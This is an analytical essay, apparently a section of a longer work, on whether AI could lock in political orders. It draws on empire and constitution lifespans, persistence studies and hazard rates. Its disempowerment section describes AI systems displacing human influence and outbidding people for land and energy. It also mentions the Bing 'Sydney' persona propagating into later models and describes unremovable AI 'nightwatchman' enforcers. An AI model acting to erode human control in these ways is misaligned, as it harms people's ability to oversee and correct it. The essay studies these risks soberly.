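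Even a dominant institution's aims could come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that wants to keep power, obey a human population and avoid interfering with that population's beliefs. If a new technology led the people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. A dictatorship that cared only about power would not face this choice, so new technology might threaten liberal orders more than dictatorships.

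### Technological maturity

Inventions may eventually run out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for a state close to the limit of what technology can do, and Finnveden and colleagues use it for the point when people have discovered all the major technologies. After that, no new weapon or industry would shift wealth and power. Karnofsky adds that governments now tolerate change partly because they hope to improve people's lives. As less remains to improve, more of them might prefer to keep things as they are.

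Technological maturity would greatly weaken the argument from speed. If only a limited number of inventions could overthrow an order, faster thinking would bring those inventions closer together without adding to them. An AI society might go through ten thousand years of discovery in ten calendar years and then have very little left to discover. Most of the hundred thousand experienced years in the following century would produce few new inventions.

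Very fast growth seems unlikely to last. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 10^80-fold in 22 years, and 10^80 is a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. But important discoveries could continue after growth slows, and permanence depends on how quickly the danger from them shrinks. Suppose an order begins with a 1 per cent chance per year of falling to an invention, and this annual chance halves every century. The order then has about a 49 per cent chance of surviving the first century and a 24 per cent chance of never falling to an invention. If the annual chance instead levels off at 0.1 per cent, the order will almost certainly fall within ten thousand years.

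Upheavals can also happen without new inventions. Rome had more than twenty emperors in the fifty years after 235 AD, a period of little technological change, as generals with loyal troops fought over the throne. Technological maturity would not stop quarrels of this kind, or shifting coalitions like those of Hanson's em clans. Whether loyal AI systems could stop them is a separate question from whether inventions run out.

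An order set up early also has to survive the fastest period of invention in history before it can benefit from the calm after invention slows. It could try to stay far enough ahead to adopt every important technology first. Or it could ban research, but then it would never reach technological maturity, and anyone who escaped the ban could still develop the inventions it had avoided. The Tokugawa government was in roughly that position when American steam warships arrived in 1853.

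The order that becomes permanent might therefore be whichever one is in place when the dangerous inventions run out, rather than the one that emerged from the first critical juncture of the AI age. Early choices could still matter a great deal by influencing who the later contenders are, but several regimes might rise and fall in between.

### Earlier predictions of a final order

People have often declared a political order permanent. In Virgil's Aeneid, Jupiter promises the Romans an empire without end, but the western empire fell in the fifth century. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. These failed predictions are weak evidence about AI, because the rulers and poets who made them had obvious reasons to do so and no new means of making a political order last.

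George Orwell's prediction of October 1945 is a closer parallel because it rested on a new technology. Orwell argued that atomic bombs would be so difficult to make that only two or three great states would have them. These states would be unconquerable and their subjects would have no means of revolt, so the world might become as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. Two superpowers did emerge, and they never fought a full-scale war with each other. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads when it dissolved in 1991. They had protected it from invasion but not from the internal problems that caused its collapse.

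The decay of past orders is only weak evidence against permanence, because AI could act on the internal causes of decay too. AI may prove to be like earlier technologies, which protected regimes from some dangers and exposed them to others, or it may be the first technology able to replace every person on whom a regime depends. Both hypotheses predict that regimes without AI would eventually fall, so we cannot use their fall to determine which is true.

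Much of the disagreement may come from how people read the history of technology. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. They focus on whether AGI would transform society, but the same division appears in the debate over permanence. People who see AI as the latest in a series of technologies that includes printing and steam will expect it to create new elites and later ruin them, while those who think earlier regimes fell mainly because they had to rely on people will expect that pattern to end.

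The failed predictions are stronger evidence that forecasters are unreliable than that technology cannot make an order permanent. Orwell had a plausible mechanism and was right about part of it, but he missed the causes of collapse that it did not affect. Anyone who now predicts a permanent order could be making the same mistake. Hanson's critics can fairly answer that a prediction of endless erosion might fail similarly, by assuming that the causes of past collapses will persist.

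## The case that some features would last and others would not

Hanson describes a world of constant competition, and Finnveden and colleagues describe a stable institution. Both could be partly right, because the features of a political outcome can last for very different lengths of time. A government might fall within decades while the borders it drew or the faith it spread last for centuries. In his 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill concentrates on whether values persist, which he thinks matters much more than whether any particular person or regime does. Other writers have argued that the lasting feature could be who owns what, or people's loss of influence over their own institutions.

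### Rulers, rules, values, resources and lost options

Rulers lose power when they die, lose elections or fall to coups. AI could keep death from ending their rule by copying their minds, and could make coups less likely by supplying loyal soldiers. But a ruler who never dies can still have a change of heart, and MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power. He thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument.

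Formal rules change when people amend them, reinterpret them or stop applying them. An AI system built to enforce a constitution could prevent all three, but strict enforcement doesn't always favour the people in charge. The Soviet constitutions of 1924, 1936 and 1977 gave every union republic the right to secede. The clause did the regime no harm for decades because no republic could safely use it. An AI system that enforced the text literally would have let Ukraine leave in 1930 if its government had asked. A regime that wanted to automate its constitution would therefore first have to rewrite it to describe how it actually governs.

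Values have changed largely because children disagreed with their parents or people persuaded each other. People who alter their own minds might also make that change last. MacAskill imagines someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire, leaving them no motive of their own to undo it. He thinks communities might press their members to make their abhorrence of racism or communism unshakeable in this way. Values can also last without a permanent regime, as Christianity did after the western Roman Empire fell. But they could still lose out to values that help their holders spread faster.

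Conquest, confiscation and new industries have redistributed wealth, and AI could speed up each of them on Earth. In space, distances might instead slow redistribution by making conquest impractical. Owners could still sell or give away what they had, but MacAskill points out that the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one.

Finally, a juncture can destroy an option, and human extinction is the extreme case. MacAskill argues that even extinction would determine less about the future than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50 per cent. If none did, he gives around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply a less than 25 per cent chance that it stays empty. AI is both a possible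 cause of extinction and a possible successor to humanity, since AI systems that killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. They might even be able to recreate people from stored genomes, but would do so only if they chose to.

Some of these features need more upkeep than others. An extinct species stays extinct without any effort, but someone has to keep passing on a set of values, checking that officials follow the rules and defeating the ruler's challengers. AI that is good at upkeep would therefore make the largest difference to values, rules and rulers, which have been the least durable in the past.

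### How people could lose influence for good

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could survive but permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The process could begin in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. Firms pay people because their work is useful, and make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does the work better, wages fall, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insist on human decisions also fall behind competitors that let AI decide. The expectation of automation could speed this up, because people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to automate.

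Culture has depended on people too. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting creed could be. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, spread and select ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then be made to behave similarly with a few lines of prompting.

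States have served their citizens partly because they needed citizens' taxes and labour. Governments that rely on oil revenue can give their citizens less attention, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

Each of these losses would make the others harder to reverse. Suppose people lose their wages and the government taxes AI companies to replace that income. People would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If they ask it to protect them from AI-generated propaganda, they give it power over what they read. If they demand more direct control of the government instead, whoever shapes public opinion gains that control. Laws that require human oversight would help for a while, but companies would have reason to evade them, and countries that enforced them might fall behind countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect such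 limits to be mostly stopgaps.

People might live well throughout what the paper calls relative disempowerment, growing richer while a shrinking share of the economy served them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have more means of expression than ever but little influence within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford to live.

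Neither version requires a stable order. Companies could fail and governments could fall faster than ever, as long as their successors did not need people either. Probability theorists call this kind of trap a closed class, which resembles an absorbing state except that the process may keep moving among several states inside it. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 50 per cent chance of falling each decade, and that one in every ten thousand new governments restores people's influence. After a thousand years the original government would almost certainly be gone, but the chance that people had regained their influence would be only about 0.5 per cent. The argument for permanence requires the chance of restoration to be very small, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no estimate.

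### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose influence if AI systems were aligned. Human labour might become worthless, but some people would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. Competition might also push the wages of AI systems down to the cost of running them, which would leave them nothing to save. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses that everyone losing influence despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

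Kulveit replied that owners keep their property only while a state protects it, and that formal power is different from actual power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI systems could do as they pleased. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same.

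A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as an example of gradual loss. But the monarchy is still a good example of a lasting loss, because none of the dozens of British governments since then has restored the crown's old powers.

Even if Davidson's objection is right, the loss of influence could still be permanent for nearly all of humanity, since a few hundred owners might keep theirs while everyone else lost it. But owners who still controlled their AI systems could reverse the loss by deciding to share power again, whereas nobody could do so in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

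Davidson also expects people to notice a gradual problem and respond to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection from sociology. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the loss worse and omit feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict. People also react to what they expect, so a widespread belief that AI is about to make them powerless could cause an upheaval before that happens, and the upheaval might change the course of history.

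Jedlička is persuasive about the early stages, when people still have jobs to walk out of and votes that politicians need. His objection has less force later, because disempowerment gradually removes these means of resistance. Subramanyam Sahoo (2026), whose work *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises, adds that people who delegate more decisions to AI may lose the skills they would need to take them back. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* itself questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, people have less influence to lose, but also less chance of stopping the process.

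### Dividing the stars

Suppose that two leading powers agree in the 2040s to divide the galaxy's star systems along a line, and that both governments later collapse. The division could still last, because settlers would already be in place on each side and their descendants might keep the same territory under very different governments.

The powers might have to agree soon after AI brings rapid growth. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. Each probe could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. But the two powers might not stay equal until launch. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could gain perhaps a billion times the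 energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and could then outgrow its rivals without a war. It would have little reason to respect a boundary agreed when they were equals.

Current law would not support the division either. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from appropriating celestial bodies. Countries that signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles led by the United States, interpret the treaty as allowing them to extract resources, but the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that China and Russia have declined to join. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, notes that the treaty also requires oversight of private organisations in space, so settlers who left as a company would still answer to some government, at least in law.

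Distance might protect the claims better than law would. 80,000 Hours' *War in Space* considers a laser attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda. The attackers would see targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course.

Invaders would have to carry fuel for braking, according to an argument quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). Equipment at home could help launch their ships, but nobody at the destination would help them stop. The fuel they need grows exponentially with speed. At speeds well below that of light, a ship's mass before braking divided by its mass afterwards equals e^(v/u), where v is the ship's speed and u is the speed of its exhaust. A ship travelling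 three times as fast as its exhaust would therefore need a mass of about 20 tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that arrived. The first settlers would have to brake too, but they could send one small probe and build everything else from local materials, whereas an invasion fleet would have to arrive strong enough to fight.

This protection is strongest between galaxies. The nearest star to the Sun is only about four light years away, so neighbours within the Milky Way could watch and attack one another far more easily. A boundary within the galaxy would probably need active enforcement.

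Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes what that might involve. Punishment would come too late across such distances, so every probe would carry its colony's enforcer, a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman, which would remain stronger than anything the colonists built. It would stop them from sending probes to star systems that belonged to others, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. To do this, it might have to monitor every large industrial site and check any new superintelligent AI. It would also need a secure way to receive new rules from a legitimate authority, which would be difficult if the governments that wrote the first ones no longer existed.

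The Forethought proposal acknowledges that the nightwatchmen would themselves be a form of lock-in, because colonists could govern themselves in most respects but could not remove them. If every copy had the same bug, every colony would be in danger at once. Using several designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The proposal suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies out of one another's reach.

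The division of resources would outlast its founders only if attack were so difficult that owners could defend their shares without outside help, or if a small set of rules lasted as long as the division did. Even perfect enforcement of property rights might not keep the same people in possession. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that a far more capable AI system could find a legally binding way to get humans to sign away their property.

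Even if their line held, the founders might not like the result. Colonies would slowly diverge from the societies that sent them, so after a million years the descendants of a liberal democracy might be running a tyranny on its side of the line. The division would still affect who existed and how much they owned, but it would preserve the founders' purposes only if their values also lasted.

### Why one answer is not enough

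The question "Does AI cause lock-in?" is too coarse because AI may lock in some features and not others. Suppose that rulers, rules, values, the division of resources and the loss of some option each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming nearly permanent. The chance that at least one did would be 41 per cent, but the chance that all five did would be one in 100,000. Two people who agreed on all these figures could still give opposite answers if one took "lock-in" to mean that at least one feature becomes nearly permanent and the other took it to mean that all five do.

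The real chances that these features last would depend on one another. A world government might lock in its rules and the division of resources together, while a regime under pressure from rivals might abandon its rules to save its rulers. Evidence about one feature can therefore be a poor guide to another. The Soviet collapse is evidence about how long ruling parties last, but it is weak evidence about whether settlers could keep control of a distant star.

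Separating the features does make it easier for forecasters to cheat, because almost every event has some lasting effect and they can choose afterwards which one to count. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide newly discovered lands along a line in the Atlantic. Other European powers ignored the line, Portuguese settlers moved far beyond it, and both crowns lost their mainland American empires in the 1820s. A forecaster who had predicted that the line or the empires would be permanent would have been wrong, but could still claim success because about half of South America's people live in a Portuguese-speaking country.

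## How long past political outcomes lasted

Spain ruled most of its mainland American empire for about three centuries, which is close to the average for an empire. Researchers have compiled lists of empires, premodern states, constitutions and modern regimes, and have estimated how long each tends to last and whether it becomes more or less likely to end as it ages. Typical lifespans range from less than 20 years for a national constitution to two or three hundred years for an empire. Economists have also studied a different kind of permanence, looking for effects that lasted long after the arrangements that caused them had ended. Some of their evidence is much weaker than it first appeared.

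### Empires

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) is a statistical study of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. The average empire lasted about 220 years, but half lasted 130 years or less, and Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted a thousand. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reproduces the data.

Arbesman found that the lifespans of empires roughly follow an exponential distribution, which statisticians call memoryless because an empire's chance of ending in any given year doesn't depend on its age. With an average lifespan of 220 years, that chance is about 0.45 per cent. At that rate, about 63 per cent of empires would reach their hundredth year, and 63 per cent of those would reach their two hundredth.

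Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. The curve had a similar shape, but the empires lasted longer, 298 years on average, and half lasted more than 210. With that average and a constant hazard rate, about six of the 168 would be expected to last a thousand years, and at least five did. The data did not depart significantly from the exponential curve in a statistical test. Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the curve is right, and the test was also lenient because it compared the data with a curve fitted to the same data.

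Ciliberti also estimated the size of each empire over time by counting how many modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived empires shrank in the last fifth of their lives, but the average empire was still about its usual size when it fell. So looking strong and steady is poor evidence that a political order will last.

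Both averages depend on decisions about when an empire began and ended. Arbesman used data from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, whose *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978) explains how awkward these decisions can be. The Hyksos, who came from Syria, conquered Egypt around 1650 BC and gradually adopted its culture. Taagepera treated their rule as a break, so he counted Egypt's Middle and New Empires separately, at 300 and 500 years. Treating the Hyksos as another Egyptian dynasty might instead give a single empire of record length. Taagepera considered an empire to have ended if it broke down for more than 30 per cent of its previous duration, a threshold he admitted was rather arbitrary.

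An empire's measured lifespan can depend heavily on how it is defined. The New Assyrian Empire existed for nearly three centuries, from about 900 to 608 BC, but is listed at only 80 years in Arbesman's data, roughly how long it held more than half of its peak territory. Elam is listed at a thousand years in Arbesman's data and about two thousand in Ciliberti's. Different definitions could easily double or halve an average, but no reasonable definition would turn a few centuries into the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could make possible.

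### Whether states become more fragile with age

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Arbesman about age. They applied survival analysis, a method also used to study human deaths and mechanical failures, to hundreds of premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off.

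Luke Kemp, a co-author, described the work in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The pattern appeared in two databases, of 324 and 291 states. It remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end because of a disputed succession or because the ruling family loses power. They also tried early and late estimates of each state's start and end dates, since historians often disagree about them.

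The two findings differ mainly about young states. A state founded last year is as likely to fall next year as one that has stood for two centuries if Arbesman is right, but much less likely to if Scheffer and colleagues are right. In both accounts, a state's yearly risk of falling is roughly constant after the first two centuries, so neither supports the idea that a state becomes secure once it is old enough.

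There is some evidence for a third pattern, in which the risk of ending eventually falls with age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which would imply this pattern. But 22 cases are too few to distinguish a power law from other curves with much confidence.

A small sample could also explain why Arbesman found no ageing. Kemp points out that Arbesman's data stop at AD 600 and leave out some earlier empires. But Ciliberti found no ageing either, with four times as many cases over a much longer period. The results may also differ because the researchers counted an empire's age from different points. Ciliberti found that empires were, on average, already about two thirds of their greatest size when their recorded history as empires began. If many of them had existed as smaller states for a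 century or more by then, they would have been through much of the period in which Scheffer and colleagues found that risk rises.

Gaps in the historical record could also make the risk of collapse appear to rise with a state's age when it doesn't. A state that collapsed after five years is less likely to have left inscriptions, or to have an encyclopedia entry, than one that lasted 500. If the databases omit many such short-lived states, young states will look safer than they were. Differences between states create a bias in the opposite direction. If some states are sturdy from the start and others are fragile, the fragile ones fall first, so the average risk of collapse among the remaining states declines even if no individual state becomes safer. Scheffer and colleagues found a rising risk despite this second bias, which strengthens their result, but the missing short-lived states could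 still explain some of the rise.

Archaeology provides some independent evidence for ageing. In the BBC article, Kemp describes how the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west went through repeated cycles of growth and crisis. Just before each collapse, their populations took longer to recover from shocks such as droughts. This would be expected if societies lose resilience, but neither case shows why they lose it. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons.

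Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, blame the cost of administration. Their model is

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt))

where x is the empire's territory, r is the rate at which it would expand without any burden, and t is the number of years before or after its peak. The term e^(αt) is the burden of running the empire, which grows by the same proportion every year. Long before the peak the burden is close to zero and the empire grows at nearly the full rate r. At the peak the burden equals 1 and growth stops, and after that the empire shrinks faster and faster in proportion to its size.

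Roman and colleagues fitted this curve to 14 empires, including the British, Mongol and Mughal empires and Nazi Germany. In the best fit for Britain, the burden grows at about 7 per cent a year. The staff of the Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 officers overseas around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

These fits are less impressive than they look. All 14 empires had already risen and fallen, and the formula can only produce a rise followed by a fall. Roman and colleagues also removed some sudden losses of territory from the data as probable quirks of record-keeping. One was Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its area between 1820 and 1822, but Brazil did declare independence in 1822. A growing burden may also be a result of decline as well as a cause. In Qing China, their other main example, spending rose mostly because the government was fighting large rebellions.

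Researchers also disagree about how much outside shocks matter. Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, said in a Washington State University release that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society. Ciliberti thinks that large empires are more likely to fall because of a rare outside event, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. But this argument relies on a model of growth with no internal cause of collapse, so Ciliberti could hardly have found one with it. Lifespans alone cannot settle the disagreement, because slow internal weakening and a run of bad luck can produce the same lifespan.

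### Constitutions and regimes

Written constitutions are much shorter-lived than empires. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) recorded all 792 constitutions they could identify in independent states between 1789 and 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. They estimated that half of constitutions end by age 18 and only 19 per cent reach age 50. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years.

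How long constitutions last varies widely by region. They have typically lasted about 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The risk of replacement peaks at around ten years and again at around 35, and it only starts to decline as a constitution approaches 50. Too few constitutions are older than that to say much about their risk, but even very old ones can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

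Constitutions have become less durable, with an average lifespan of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since. Elkins and colleagues still found a decline after accounting for coups, defeats in war and other known risks. Governments became far better at keeping records and communicating over this period, but those improvements were evidently not enough to make constitutions last longer.

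Elkins and colleagues also found that flexible constitutions last longer than rigid ones. They estimated that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. They argue that leaders sooner or later want to do something the constitution forbids, especially in a crisis, and may discard the constitution if they can't amend it. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one.

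A constitution may have lasted because people kept changing its contents. Most amendments are small, but South Korea has formally amended its constitution several times in ways that amounted to writing a new one. This suggests that making rules impossible to change may not preserve them. But rigid rules have tended to fail because powerful people could ignore them, so this evidence would apply to a constitution enforced by AI only if leaders could still get around the AI.

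Constitutions and regimes can also outlast each other. Chile's 1980 constitution, adopted under Augusto Pinochet, stayed in force with amendments after the country returned to democracy. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions between 1844 and the early 2000s, many of which made little difference to how authoritarian its government was. Only about half of all new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime.

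Regimes have mostly been short-lived. In a 1999 study of authoritarian governments, the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, describes a later and larger data set, which covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and separates the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime. When an autocrat loses power, a colleague may take over and continue the regime, as happened in Egypt after Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981. Otherwise the country becomes a democracy, or a different group sets up a new autocracy.

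About half of the regime changes in those data replaced one autocracy with another, so a country can be autocratic for a century without any single regime lasting 20 years.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 countries and other political units from 1789 to 2016. It defines a regime by the formal and informal rules for choosing leaders. Breakdowns have come in waves and have not become steadily rarer. The most common kinds are coups and changes guided by the people in power. The same people can go on ruling after a guided change, so a high rate of regime breakdown does not always mean that rulers were losing control.

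### Effects that outlasted their causes

The economist Melissa Dell studied one of the best-known examples of a lasting effect in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, under a forced labour system called the mita, Spanish authorities made more than 200 indigenous communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared Peruvian districts on either side of part of the old boundary. Almost two centuries after the mita ended, households on the mita side consumed about 25 per cent less, and stunted growth was about six percentage points more common among their children.

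Dell traced part of the difference to land ownership. Spanish officials kept large landowners out of the mita districts to stop them competing with the mines for workers. Outside the boundary, landowners with secure property rights had the influence to get roads built. The mita districts still had fewer roads when Dell studied them, and more of their people were subsistence farmers.

In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents listing enslaved people's ethnic origins to estimate how many people slave traders took from each part of Africa between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people relative to their land area tended to be the poorest in 2000. To test whether the slave trades caused this poverty, Nunn used each country's distance from the places where buyers wanted slaves, which affected how many people traders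 took but should not otherwise have affected later incomes.

In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied how long anti-Jewish attitudes lasted in German towns. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many towns blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them. The study compared these towns with others that had Jewish communities but no recorded massacre. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in towns that had seen a massacre nearly 600 years earlier. These towns also gave the Nazi party more votes in 1928. Many of them had expelled their Jews and had none for centuries, so the hatred seems to have survived even where no Jews lived. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

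### Whether these effects are real

Morgan Kelly, an economic historian, argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many such findings could be statistical accidents, because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. Suppose a study covers 300 towns in ten regions, and the towns within each region are nearly identical. The study has about ten independent observations, but an ordinary statistical test treats it as having 300, and so understates the margin of error by a factor of about five and a half. Two unrelated maps can then appear strongly related because each has a few large patches of high and low values.

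Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. In one test, he replaced the historical variable with spatial noise, meaning random numbers generated so that nearby places had similar values. The noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. When he then used the real history to explain noise, it often appeared to succeed. His follow-up paper, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), adjusted 25 studies for broad geographical trends. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the best-known results were no longer statistically significant.

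Adjusting for regional patterns can also remove real effects. Empires and labour systems usually covered whole regions, so their consequences should be regional too. If a researcher first subtracts everything that varies smoothly across a map, a true legacy of the Habsburg Empire might disappear along with the false ones. A legacy that fails such a test may therefore still be real, but a study that can't distinguish a legacy from a regional coincidence is not good evidence of one.

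A better defence is to compare places that are close together, as Dell did at the mita boundary and Voigtländer and Voth did with nearby towns. Nunn's study is more vulnerable because it covers only about 50 countries and distance from the slave markets varies smoothly across the continent. But close comparisons do not guarantee reliable results. Kelly found that studies with apparently credible designs did no better overall than simple ones.

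Evidence from the intervening years can help where statistics can't. Dell's argument is stronger because it identifies intermediate steps, from land ownership to roads to farming, that historians can check separately. A study that links the fourteenth century to the twentieth without such evidence relies almost entirely on its statistical test. It seems likely that some effects last for centuries, but published estimates of their size are probably too high, and it isn't safe to assume that most historical events leave such effects.

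### The difference between an arrangement and its traces

Even if all these findings were correct, they would show only that political arrangements can leave lasting effects, not that the arrangements themselves last. An arrangement survives only if people keep operating it, but its effects can remain because nobody has undone them. The mita ended in 1812, and no official has enforced it since. The Spanish crown wanted silver, and the poverty Dell found serves none of the crown's purposes. Slave traders and their customers did not intend to make African countries poor in 2000 either.

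A constitution stays in force until someone replaces it, so it makes sense to ask how likely it is to end each year. An event's effect on incomes or attitudes usually fades gradually. If the effect lost a tenth of its strength every generation, about 12 per cent would remain after 20 generations, or roughly 500 years. A large enough study might detect that remainder and correctly report that the event still had effects, although most of the original effect had gone.

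Persistence studies are most relevant to lock-in in the looser sense, a narrowing of the range of long-run outcomes. The lifespans of states and constitutions, which have been short, are a better guide to whether a ruler could preserve a regime or a set of aims.

### Missing cases

The lists of states and empires leave out much of history. Taagepera included only political units that covered more than 25,000 square kilometres and for which enough information survives. The cities of the Indus valley may have belonged to one of the largest states of their time, but Taagepera could only guess at its territory. Short-lived states are the most likely to be missing from the record, so the average lifespan of all states was probably shorter than the published figures.

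Some choices remove long-lived cases instead. Kemp left 30 political units out of the MOROS database because their dates were too uncertain or they might not qualify as states. Two of them, Elam and the Venetian Empire, are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. MOROS also leaves out city-states. A researcher looking for the most durable political orders would want to put these cases back.

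The word "end" also covers very different events in MOROS. It can mean that a society lost its government and much of its population, that one warlord replaced another, or that a republic became an empire. China had many dynasties between 221 BC and 1912, and each change of dynasty counts as an end, yet the office of emperor lasted, with interruptions, for more than 2,100 years. Imperial China was thus a series of fairly short-lived orders when measured by ruling families, although its form of government was one of the most durable in history.

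Persistence studies have their own selection problem. Economists are more likely to study a historical event if they suspect it had lasting effects, and journals are more likely to publish the result if it did. Hundreds of forced-labour systems, massacres and border changes may have had no detectable lasting effect, and few people would write a paper about them.

None of these states had AI, so they show how often political orders end without it. Estimating what AI would change also requires knowing why each order ended and how many of those endings loyal machines could have prevented. MOROS gives dates for more than 440 states but does not yet give the reasons they fell, which Kemp hopes to add.

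## What removing some causes of collapse does to expected duration

If loyal machines had prevented some of the collapses of past states, how long those states lasted would have depended on how much danger came from each cause and how much remained. Even a complete record of why they fell would not directly show how long that would have been. Removing most of the danger may add only a few decades to a state's life, while removing the last small part can add thousands of years.

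### How hazards add up

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that an order ends at time t, given that it has lasted until then. To last a century, an order has to get through every day of that century, so its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of getting through each day. Multiplying a great many chances that are all slightly below one gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

where S(t) is the chance that the order still stands after t years. The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate up to year t, and statisticians call it the cumulative hazard. It isn't a probability and can exceed 1. A cumulative hazard of 1 leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival, and a cumulative hazard of 4 leaves about 2 per cent.

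If the hazard rate is a constant h, the formula becomes S(t) = e^(−ht) and the average duration is 1/h. Half of all orders end within about 0.69/h, which is shorter than the average because a few long-lived orders pull the average up.

When several causes threaten the same order, their hazard rates add. An order that might fall to a coup or an invasion falls to whichever comes first, and over a short enough period the chance of both happening is negligible.

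Suppose, for illustration, that each year an order has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing from each of three causes (succession, splits within the elite and people's refusal to cooperate) and a 0.5 per cent chance from each of two others (drift in its aims and defeat by outsiders). Its total chance of collapse is 4 per cent a year, so it lasts 25 years on average.

| Causes that remain | Total yearly hazard | Average duration | Chance of lasting 200 years |
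|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4% | 25 years | 0.03% |
| All except succession | 3% | 33 years | 0.2% |
| Refusal, drift and outside defeat | 2% | 50 years | 2% |
| Drift and outside defeat | 1% | 100 years | 14% |
| Outside defeat only | 0.5% | 200 years | 37% |

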